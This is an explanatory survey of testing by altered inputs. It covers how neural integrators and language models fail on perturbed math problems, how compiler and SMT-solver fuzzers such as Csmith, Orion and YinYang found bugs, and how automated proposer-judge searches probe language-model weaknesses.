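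Differentiating that answer, (1/17) sin(83x), gives (83/17) cos(83x), or about 4.88 cos(83x). The problem was to integrate 17 cos(83x), so the answer is wrong. The altered problem isn't harder for a person, and if anything it is easier, because the correct coefficient, 17/83, is already in lowest terms.

Welleck and colleagues found this failure with a hand-written template and then gave it to SAGGA as a seed. SAGGA then found others, such as 17 cos(47x), for which the network returned sin(47x). It also found failures on constants. The network integrated −103 correctly, but for −104 it returned x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. The correct antiderivative is −104x.

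### How often the network failed

Welleck and colleagues measured failure rates with hand-written templates. They gave simple functions random coefficients of up to 100, a range that the training data covered well. They also took problems from outside the training set that the network had solved, and multiplied or divided them by a constant or added them together. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

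| Problems | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| k₁e^(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Solved problem multiplied by a constant | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Solved problem divided by a constant | 13.7 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| Sum of two solved problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Sum of four solved problems | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |

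The network never failed to integrate k₁ ln(k₂x), where it only has to copy the coefficients into k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1), or k₁x, where it always has to divide the coefficient by 2. It failed more than a quarter of the time on exponentials and cosines, which require dividing one varying coefficient by another. When a solved problem was multiplied by a constant, the network's first answer was wrong about one time in six, although this should be even simpler because the correct answer is multiplied by the same constant.

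The network did worse on sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a system that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. The network correctly integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it answered x²⁰⁵/205. On sums of two such powers, with exponents or roots of up to 1,000, Fail@1 was 84.9%. The large numbers may partly explain this, because 99.4% of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data were no greater than 100. The sums in the table are a fairer test because Welleck and colleagues kept them within the lengths seen in training.

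The network also did badly beyond its training range. It was trained on formulas with up to 15 operations, and Fail@1 was 1.6% on new formulas of that size. Fail@1 rose to 10.7% for formulas generated with a limit of 20 operations and to 59.2% with a limit of 35. For some simple functions, the failure rate approached 100% as the coefficients grew.

Checking more answers helped with simple functions. For exponentials, the failure rate fell from about 30% with one answer to about 3% with 500. The network often listed the right answer but ranked it far too low. When none of the 500 was right, it still gave its first answer an average probability of 94%. But checking 50 answers per problem for 3,000 sums of powers took over two hours, compared with about five minutes for one.

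Two features of the scoring affect these failure rates in opposite ways. Welleck and colleagues checked derivatives with SymPy, an open-source algebra system, and counted an answer as correct if SymPy ran out of time. This lowers the rates, though they made an exception for the Fail@50 figures on sums of solved problems, where timeouts were unusually common. But SymPy sometimes fails to establish that two equal expressions are equal, and the rates are higher because it rejects some correct answers. They left out problems with hyperbolic functions because SymPy was poor at simplifying them. Readers can check the error on 17 cos(83x) by hand, but the rates for long sums are less certain.

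### Failures that no system could avoid

When SAGGA was free to make any change, it found many problems whose integrals the network could not express. The integral of −2 sin(42/x) needs the cosine integral, a special function that Lample and Charton had left out of the training data. Another problem it found, −100xˣ, has no antiderivative in ordinary functions.

The search for failures close to solved problems ran into the same difficulty. The network could integrate −x² + x + log(4) tan(x), but SAGGA found that it failed when tan(x) was replaced with tan(2x²). The distance between the two formulas is small because they look alike, but tan(2x²) has no antiderivative in elementary functions (those built from powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions). Welleck and colleagues list this as a robustness failure, but even a perfect integrator limited to those functions would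 have failed.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. The network returned a false formula for tan(2x²), which a developer may want to prevent. But this error gives no reason to think the network failed to learn a rule, because no rule would have produced a correct formula. The failure on 17 cos(83x) does give a reason to think so, because the rule that solves 30 cos(39x) also solves it.

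### ASyMOB: 100 problems become 35,368

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) tests large language models on mutated problems and allows only changes that do not substantially alter the mathematical challenge or the technique required. For example, it allows changing ∫ x²eˣ dx to ∫ x²e^(Fx) dx, because the solver can substitute t = Fx and proceed as before. It excludes ∫ x^(2B)eˣ dx because the answer involves the gamma function.

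They started with 100 seeds from university-level mathematics, of which they took 55 from existing benchmarks and olympiads and wrote the other 45. The topics are integrals, differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions. For each seed, they added between two and five symbols by hand, and a program generated the remaining variants. One seed asks for the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). The program could alter it in three ways:

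- A *symbolic* change adds letters. With C in the exponent and A in front, the answer becomes A·e^(C/4).
- A *numeric* change replaces the letters with whole numbers of up to ten digits. With 838310 in place of C and no other changes, the answer is e^(838310/4).
- An *equivalence* change inserts a complicated expression that equals 1, such as sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), and leaves the answer as it was.

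ASyMOB has no feedback loop like SAGGA's. Every model gets the same variants, whether or not earlier models failed on them. This makes the scores easier to compare, but many of the problems may be uninformative. A later section describes newer searches in which a language model proposes the changes and learns from the results.

Across 18 model set-ups, average success fell from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the full set of 35,368 problems. The second figure depends on the mix of variants, because equivalence variants make up 55% of the set and success on them averaged about 42%, compared with about 58% on symbolic variants. The table shows success rates in per cent for SymPy and for some of the language models, working without code. The last column also includes 10,000 extra numeric variants that Shalyt and colleagues used to measure consistency.

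| System | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

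The three strongest models kept more than 80% of their seed scores on the full set, while GPT-4o-mini kept 27%. The top three's lead over the other models was much larger on the altered problems than on the seeds, and Shalyt and colleagues suggest this may be a shift to a new level of robustness. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Shalyt and colleagues take the general fall in scores as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns. SymPy's results are a reason for caution, because it works by fixed algorithms and can't have memorised the seeds, yet it fell from 100% to 39.2%. Part of that fall is due to selection, because the researchers had checked every seed with computer algebra. But many of the variants must also be harder, because they contain longer expressions and the equivalence variants need extra simplification. The researchers included this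 extra work on purpose and confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted expression on its own.

In these tests, the best evidence against difficulty as the explanation for failure comes from variants in which every added symbol is replaced by 1. Such a problem is mathematically identical to the seed problem and only slightly longer, and a person would hardly notice the change, yet success fell by half or more in some cases.

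The large number of variants also makes the results look more precise than they are. If a model can't solve a seed, it will probably fail on many of that seed's variants too. Treating all 35,368 problems as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points. After allowing for shared seeds, Shalyt and colleagues put it at about 2.4 points, the same as for about 1,440 independent problems. Adding new seeds would therefore improve precision more than adding variants of existing ones.

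The answer checker caused a smaller problem. It uses SymPy to compare expressions, both by simplifying them and by substituting random numbers, and accepts an answer if either method confirms it. About 4% of the extracted answers could not be converted into SymPy's format, and the researchers excluded these from the scores. They say such answers were usually broken or irrelevant, so excluding them probably inflates the scores of the models that produced them.

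### Where computer algebra fails and a language model succeeds

SymPy couldn't simplify two of the five harder expressions that equal 1. One is sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1)))/(Qx). This logarithm is the inverse sinh of Qx, so the numerator is Qx and the whole expression is 1. The language models applied this identity and solved many problems that contained the expression. Shalyt and colleagues also report that when they added symbols to the limit above, WolframAlpha, an online service from the makers of Mathematica, gave a false value for it.

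GPT-4o and the algebra systems all failed on one integral. When the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution and then use computer algebra, Mathematica solved the simplified version. The ability to run code generally helped the weaker models most. It raised GPT-4o's score on the seeds from 40% to 76%, but made little difference to the strongest models and sometimes lowered their scores.

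These examples are also useful for testing algebra systems. A variant that a language model solves but SymPy doesn't can serve as a bug report without further work, because the answer is already known from the seed.

### Altered word problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school math word problems. They turned each question into a template with gaps for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of it. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

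However, some of the new numbers were larger. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov examined a template about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys, but the template picks a number between 100 and 500, so it can never reproduce the original. They used Phi-3.5-mini's results on plain additions to estimate its chance of getting all the arithmetic right, which was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with more suitable ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the estimated gap for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points.

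Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are larger overall. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. About half of those eight changes were no longer significant after they allowed for the larger numbers. The causes seemed to differ between models. One model's drop disappeared when it wrote code to do the arithmetic, while two others did worse only with the original style of prompt, which suggests they relied on learned patterns. A real drop can still fail to reach significance, because a score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points.

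Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models they checked were almost perfect at arithmetic with numbers of this size. They also argue that anyone who understands a question will still get it right after the names change. This second argument is a good one, because changing names leaves the arithmetic the same, but scores on renamed questions were much closer to the originals.

The most striking drop in scores came from adding irrelevant remarks. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller ones. On questions of this kind, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and the strongest model, o1-preview, scored only 77.4%.

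*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions are not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. But another model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the remarks to be irrelevant. In one rejected remark, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be two-pointers, not three-pointers, which could change the total. On the 117 questions with irrelevant remarks, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

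Many of the apparent errors were therefore probably reasonable readings of a changed question. However, a second model acting as judge kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, though the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The filter may also have removed the most tempting remarks along with the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity doesn't explain o1-mini's mistake about the kiwis, because that question clearly asks for all of them.

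### Changing a problem so that the old method fails

A tester can also make a problem harder. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students alter 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The students wrote two versions of each, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version requires a more difficult method.

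| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The simple changes made no real difference to o1-mini's results, which is evidence that it hadn't merely memorised the answers. Lower scores on the hard versions don't show memorisation by themselves, because harder problems should lower scores anyway. The wrong answers are more informative. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the first and second speakers must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second speaker must therefore sit between the other two, which is true for a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.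 Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12, the solution to the original problem.

That kind of error suggests the model recognised a familiar problem and missed the change. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. These are rough estimates from a small sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also solved the round-table problem in half of 20 repeated attempts, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence about what it can do.

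Later benchmarks vary in how they treat difficulty. *RIDE* (2025) describes a method that rewrites questions to make them harder and estimates their difficulty from the results of many models. GPT-5 was among the models whose scores fell. The text changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) are meant to keep difficulty constant. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that leading models still lose accuracy on altered olympiad problems. Its changes range from typos and new names to versions with no solution, so what a drop means depends on the change. Humanity's First Exam, which a later section covers, also tests models on close variants of each question.

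*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower test, which changes only the numbers in word problems that a model has already solved and recalculates the answers. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, it will fail some of these problems even when they are unaltered. For example, a model with a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems will solve about 700 at the first attempt, but will fail about 210 of those 700 if given them again unchanged. A tester should therefore run the unaltered problems a second time and compare the model's results on the altered problems with its results from that second run.

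## What has this kind of testing found in compilers and logic solvers?

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions a processor can run. Compilers are good subjects for automated testing because a published standard defines what the code means and because a compiler, unlike most language models, normally produces the same result when given the same input twice. Researchers have tested compilers with random inputs since 1962.

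Compilers are among the most heavily used and tested programs, yet they make elementary mistakes on rare inputs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC, a widely used compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled the function incorrectly, so that it returned true. The likely cause is that the eight bits for 255 in one number type stand for −1 in another, and 1 is greater than −1.

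A miscompilation occurs when a compiler produces wrong machine code without reporting an error. Miscompilations are hard to trace because programmers usually look for the mistake in their own code first.

Wrong answers from SMT solvers are just as hard to notice. A verification tool may use a solver to check whether any input can trigger a particular error in a program. If the solver wrongly finds that none can, the tool will report that a faulty program is safe.

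### Fuzzing and coverage

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for failures. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input executes, and uses this to choose what to alter next:

1. Start with a few valid inputs as seeds.
2. Pick a seed and mutate it, for example by changing one character.
3. Run the program, with extra instructions inserted to record which branches it takes.
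4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input as a failure.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the seeds, even if nothing failed.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer make progress before finding any failure. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular characters. With 256 possible values for each, random guessing succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But if the program checks the characters one at a time, each correct character makes it run a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer always mutates the right position, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average.

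This loop works less well on compilers. Random changes to a C program mostly produce text that the compiler rejects before its later stages run. The loop also detects only crashes and hangs unless the tester adds a check for wrong results.

Code coverage is also only a rough guide to how well a test suite finds bugs. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite, the share of GCC's lines executed rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%, yet similar programs had exposed dozens of previously unknown bugs in GCC. Many of those bugs were probably in code that the existing tests already executed, but with values or combinations of features that didn't trigger them.

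### Csmith: random programs with only one meaning

If two compilers produce different results for a random C program, the cause may be the program rather than a compiler bug. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. A compiler may do anything with a program that executes such an operation. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose between several options.

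Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, writes random programs that avoid depending on any of these. It builds each program piece by piece and tracks what each pointer (a variable holding a memory address) may refer to. If a new piece would be unsafe, Csmith discards it and tries another. It also replaces risky arithmetic with functions that check for overflow first.

Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers or settings, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, the one that disagrees with the majority is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program.

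In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler. Of these 281 bugs, 95 produced wrong code and 186 caused crashes or other failures during compilation. The developers fixed most of the reported bugs, but the researchers don't give a separate count of confirmed ones.

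One LLVM bug came from an incorrect safety check. A compiler can shorten "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b" if a is less than b. LLVM did this to "x equals 0, or x is less than −3", although 0 is not less than −3. Its safety check compared the two numbers as unsigned integers, which made the 32-bit pattern for −3 represent 4,294,967,293. When x is 0, the original condition is true and the shortened one is false. Incorrect safety checks like this one were the most common cause of the bugs Csmith found.

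CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved most of its translation steps correct, did much better. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its unproved front end and two more involving an incomplete description of the target processor. After the developers responded, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong-code bugs.

### Equivalence modulo inputs: changing code that never runs

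Csmith needs at least two compilers or settings to compare. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, test a single compiler with a metamorphic relation instead. They run a program on a chosen input, record which statements execute, and delete some of those that don't. The output for that input must stay the same. Here is an example in simplified code:

```
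1  read x
2  y = x + 1
3  if x > 100:
4      y = 2 * y
5  print y
```

When x is 5, the program skips line 4 and prints 6. If the tester deletes line 4, the new program must also print 6 when x is 5. The two programs only need to agree on the input that the tester uses, and they can differ on others. When x is 200, the original prints 402 and the new one prints 201.

The compiler isn't given the tester's input, so it has to translate both versions correctly for every x. With line 4 present, the compiled code must be able to double y. Without line 4, the test on line 3 has no effect, so the compiler can remove that test and merge the remaining steps. Deleting code that never runs on the tester's input can therefore trigger different optimisations. If the altered program prints anything but 6, the compiler has a bug.

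Programs P and Q are *equivalent modulo inputs* for a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. This is much easier to arrange than equivalence on all inputs. If the original program has no undefined behaviour on the inputs in I, deleting statements that those inputs never execute doesn't introduce any.

Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion that makes these deletions at random. In one case, it started from a Csmith program that GCC compiled correctly. An inner loop that never ran contained the calculation 2147483647 − b and statements that changed b. Orion deleted those statements. Because b no longer changed inside the loop, GCC moved the calculation out of the loop to a place where it would run.

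But 2147483647 is the largest number that fits in a 32-bit signed integer, so the calculation overflows when b is −1. GCC detected the overflow it had introduced, treated the program's behavior as undefined, and generated code that ran forever when it should have stopped immediately.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs, marked 35 as duplicates and had not yet commented on the other 13. Among the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 made it crash and 19 caused performance problems, such as very slow compilation.

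Only one of the 195 reports came from an open-source project, while 191 came from altered Csmith programs and three from compiler test suites. The researchers still present the use of real-world code as an advantage of the method, because bugs found that way should be more likely to affect real software. Orion exposed many other inconsistencies in real projects, but the researchers couldn't shrink the code that triggered them enough to report them.

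### Semantic fusion: joining two formulas

A formula is *satisfiable* if some values of its variables make it true. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, combine two formulas with known answers into a new one whose answer follows from theirs. If two satisfiable formulas share no variables, joining them with "and" gives another satisfiable formula, but a solver could treat the halves separately. Fusion therefore links them with a new variable.

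Take the formulas "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1". Both are satisfiable, for example with x = 2 and y = −1. Now introduce z = x + y, so that x = z − y and y = z − x. Replacing one x and one y gives:

(x > 0 and z − y > 1) and (z − x < 0 and y < 1)

The old values and z = 2 + (−1) = 1 satisfy this formula. A solver that reports it as unsatisfiable is wrong, and the tester knows this without solving the formula.

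Two unsatisfiable formulas need more care, because replacing a variable can make a formula satisfiable. No number satisfies "x > 0 and x < 0", but replacing the second x with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which is true for x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The replacement is only valid if z = x + y, so Winterer and colleagues add that as a condition. They also join the two formulas with "or" to make the solver's task harder.

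The testing tool YinYang generated about 800 million formulas in four months from 75,097 seeds. This testing led to 57 bug reports for the solvers Z3 and CVC4, and the solvers' developers confirmed 45 of the bugs. Of those, 29 were wrong verdicts, 12 were crashes, and the other four were performance problems or unclassified. Eight of the wrong-verdict bugs in Z3 were present in a version released three years earlier.

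To check whether the new variable mattered, the researchers took the seeds behind 50 of the reported bugs and joined them with plain "and" or "or". This reproduced only five of the bugs.

One formula about text strings was unsatisfiable, but both solvers called it satisfiable. Differential testing would have missed this error because the solvers agreed. A shared error could also have affected the seed formulas, which the researchers sorted into satisfiable and unsatisfiable with Z3 and cross-checked with CVC4. If both solvers had been wrong about a seed, a correct answer to a fused formula could have looked like a bug.

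| | Csmith | Orion | YinYang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | GCC, LLVM | GCC, LLVM | Z3, CVC4 |
| Testing period | 3 years | 11 months | 4 months |
| Bugs reported | 281 | 195 | 57 |
| Bugs confirmed | not given | 147 | 45 |
| Wrong results | 95 | 95 | 29 |
| Crashes | 186 | 33 | 12 |
| Other | – | 19 | 4 |

The table classifies reported bugs for Csmith and confirmed bugs for the other two. Wrong results make up about a third of Csmith's bugs and almost two thirds of the others'. The totals don't show which method is best, because the teams tested different versions for different lengths of time and Orion depended on Csmith for nearly all its programs.

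All three projects continued. The EMI project, which grew out of Orion, lists 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM. By September 2022, the Yin-Yang project, which had added other methods, listed 1,664 bugs in Z3, CVC4 and CVC4's successor. Of these, 463 caused wrong verdicts.

### Shrinking failing inputs and counting faults

Csmith found the most distinct crashes with programs that averaged 81 kilobytes. No developer will search a random program of that size for a compiler bug, so the tester has to shrink it first. *Test-case reduction* does this by deleting parts of the input and keeping each deletion only if the failure persists. Suppose a compiler makes the mistake with −3 described above on line 4 of this program, where "||" means "or":

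```
1  int a = 5;
2  int x = 0;
3  a = a + 2;
4  print(x == 0 || x < -3);
5  print(a);
```

Line 4 should print 1, for "true", but it prints 0. The reducer first deletes line 1. The program no longer compiles, because line 3 uses `a`, so the reducer puts line 1 back. Deleting line 3 and then line 5 leaves the wrong output unchanged, so the reducer keeps both deletions. Nothing uses `a` now, so the reducer tries again to delete line 1 and succeeds. Only lines 2 and 4 remain, and a developer can see the mistake immediately.

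A reducer that didn't check whether the program was still valid would go further and shorten line 2 to "int x;". The program would still compile and might still print 0, but x would no longer have a defined value. Any output would then be permissible, and the developers would rightly reject the report. Regehr, Chen and colleagues found in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (2012) that the standard method, which simply removes pieces of text, often produced programs that were invalid in this way or still too large. They built reducers specifically for C. One of these, C-Reduce, also works on solver formulas, and Winterer and colleagues used it to reduce theirs.

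Le and colleagues shrank their test programs by alternating C-Reduce with an older, faster tool until neither could remove anything more. The program that exposed the GCC bug with the endless loop had 2,015 lines, and the version in the bug report has about a dozen.

Reduction also helps with *deduplication*, or working out how many separate faults caused a set of failures. A fault in a common operation can make thousands of different programs fail. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through LLVM 1.9, it crashed at a rate of 4.6%, or tens of thousands of times, but the internal checks that failed were in only 27 places in its code. The number of faults was probably higher, because the count excludes crashes that didn't involve a failed check.

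Wrong outputs are harder to group because they leave no such trace, and Yang and colleagues had no automatic way of matching them to faults. Winterer and colleagues avoided this problem by waiting until the developers had repaired a reported bug, then running the repaired solver on the remaining failing formulas. Any formula that still failed pointed to another fault or an incomplete repair.

Even careful testers can mistake a known fault for a new one. Le and colleagues made sure that every bug they reported had different symptoms, yet developers traced 35 of their 195 reports to causes that were already known. The number of failing inputs is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults, and the number of bug reports is only somewhat better.

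### Would anyone ever meet these bugs?

Some programmers doubt that bugs found by fuzzers are worth fixing. Developers and millions of users already test a mature compiler every day, so they should find the serious bugs without fuzzers. Fuzzers also use artificial programs, which may contain patterns nobody would write.

Yang and colleagues report that application developers independently rediscovered at least eight of their wrong-code bugs. GCC's developers also gave 25 of the bugs the highest priority, which required fixing them before the next release. Le and colleagues found a GCC bug with an altered random program, and others later encountered it when GCC miscompiled the video player MPlayer. These cases show that such bugs sometimes matter, but eight rediscoveries among 281 reports don't establish how often.

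Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, measured how 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed affected real software. Fuzzers had found 27 of the bugs, users had reported ten, and a formal verification project called Alive had uncovered eight. For each bug, the researchers compiled 309 software packages from the Debian operating system, about ten million lines of code, with LLVM from just before and just after the fix. They checked whether the compiler reached the faulty code, whether the resulting machine code differed, and whether the difference made any of the package's own tests fail.

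| | Found by fuzzers | Reported by users | Found by Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty code reached for at least one package | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| Machine code changed for at least one package | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of all builds changed | 5.8% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Test failures | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Almost half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed the machine code of at least one real package, but they affected only about 0.2% of functions and caused one test failure, in the command shell zsh. One Csmith bug caused another failure in a separate run on the database program SQLite, though the miscompiled code was in the test software, not in SQLite. Marcozzi and colleagues also inspected some of the changed functions by hand and judged that most of the changes were harmless or would matter only under very unusual conditions.

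More surprisingly, user-reported bugs did no more damage. Each had affected somebody's real code but rarely affected anyone else's. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that in a mature compiler, developers have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, so the remaining ones are rarely triggered, however people find them. There were only ten user-reported bugs, so their lower figures could easily be due to chance. The average for fuzzers also depends heavily on one Csmith bug, which accounts for 202 of the 477 changed builds.

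The study probably missed some failures. In the 39 packages with measurable coverage, the tests executed a median of 47% of the statements. Package developers may also have rewritten code to avoid known compiler bugs. The results apply to a mature compiler, and a newer one may have more faults that ordinary programs trigger.

The study also weakens the case for using developers' priority labels as a measure of a bug's practical impact. The four LLVM bugs marked as release blockers changed machine code in 0.8% of builds, compared with 6% for bugs of normal severity, though four bugs are a small sample.

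Rare bugs matter more if someone can trigger them on purpose. One fuzzer-found bug in the sample changed none of the 309 packages, yet other researchers had already used it to build a demonstration backdoor, a program that looks harmless in its source code but gives an attacker access once compiled. Marcozzi and colleagues regard intensive fuzzing as essential for compilers used in safety-critical software, where one failure can cost lives. For most other software, their evidence suggests that miscompilation is a minor source of failures and that fuzzer-found bugs deserve about as much attention as other bugs.

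### Test programs written by language models

Csmith has about 40,000 lines of code, most of it needed to keep its random programs valid, and its first version still left out text strings, floating-point numbers and recursion. A language model can write programs with all these features without a hand-built generator, but they may not be valid.

*Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) compares Fuzz4All, a fuzzer that asks a language model for each test program, with Csmith, which doesn't use a language model. Fuzz4All produced valid C programs only 37% of the time. These averaged 18 lines, and it could generate about 16,000 of them in 24 hours. Csmith generates about a million programs overnight, and 99.96% of them are valid. Fuzz4All found crashes in GCC but no miscompilations in any C compiler. Fuzz4All's figures come from an older model, and current models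 would probably write valid code more often, but calling a large model for every test is still slow and expensive.

Ni and Li's own tool, LegoFuzz, uses the language model only once, to build a library of functions. The model rewrites functions from 146 open-source projects, such as Linux and the database Redis, into self-contained functions that take and return numbers. LegoFuzz runs each function on random inputs, discards the invalid inputs and records the function's output for the rest. The resulting library has more than half a million functions.

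A conventional program then combines the functions without using the model again. Suppose one function contains the test x > 10, and the library records that another function, b, returns 10 when given 5. LegoFuzz can replace the test with x > b(5). The result should be the same, but the compiler now has to analyse two connected functions. Repeating this step produces valid programs of up to tens of thousands of lines.

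LegoFuzz found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations, and developers had fixed 56 of the 66 by the time of publication. The model's functions exposed no interesting bugs on their own, so combining them was essential.

Other recent tools also use the language model for a more specific task than writing whole tests at random. *Once4All* (2025) uses models to write generators, which can then produce solver formulas without the model. For compilers, *FeatureFuzz* (2026) builds tests around programming-language features that are prone to bugs, *FunFuzz* (2026) combines a language model with evolutionary search, and *GapForge* (2026) directs tests at gaps in coverage.

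Machine-learning test generators have often done worse than simpler tools. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Compiler Testing* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared generators based on earlier neural networks with Kitten, a simple tool that mutates human-written programs. Kitten found 34 distinct compiler crashes, while the neural generators found one. *Kitten* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) now offers the tool as a baseline for methods that use language models.

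Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which language models wrote programs to expose weaknesses in compilers' optimisations. They reproduced several of the original findings, including cases where a compiler had begun to generate larger code, but also found that traditional fuzzers could be more effective. On an ordinary processor, a version of Csmith produced nearly a hundred times as many test programs as language models running locally. A fair test of a new generator should therefore give an older one the same computing budget and compare the number of distinct faults each finds.

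## Can automated search find the failures of a language model?

The genetic search for failing integrals used fixed rules to alter formulas. Language models answer questions on almost any subject, and nobody can write mutation rules for all of them. Researchers therefore use a second language model to write the questions:

1. A *proposer* model writes a test question, with a reference answer if the judge needs one.
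2. The target model (the system under test) answers it.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer is right.
4. The search program records the verdict and uses it to choose what the proposer should write next.

Step 4 works much like coverage-guided fuzzing, except that the feedback is whether the target failed, not which code the input reached.

Early automated searches relied on people, as in AdaTest (Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, 2022), where a language model generated tests with human feedback. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model propose tasks for another, or for itself, and used human surveys only to check the automatic scoring. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search through a large collection of texts,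 which moves towards paragraphs similar to those that have already caused errors.

### How ProbeLLM chooses the next question

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides its search between following up known failures and looking for new ones. A search that only followed up known failures might use up its budget on one weakness, but changing the subject every time would reveal little about any of them. The system starts with benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong. A "Micro" step changes details of an earlier question but keeps its topic. A "Macro" step groups the earlier questions by similarity, shows one from each group to the proposer, which writes the new questions, and tells it to write about something else. If the target gave the wrong date for a treaty, a Micro step might ask about another treaty, and a Macro step might turn to chemistry.

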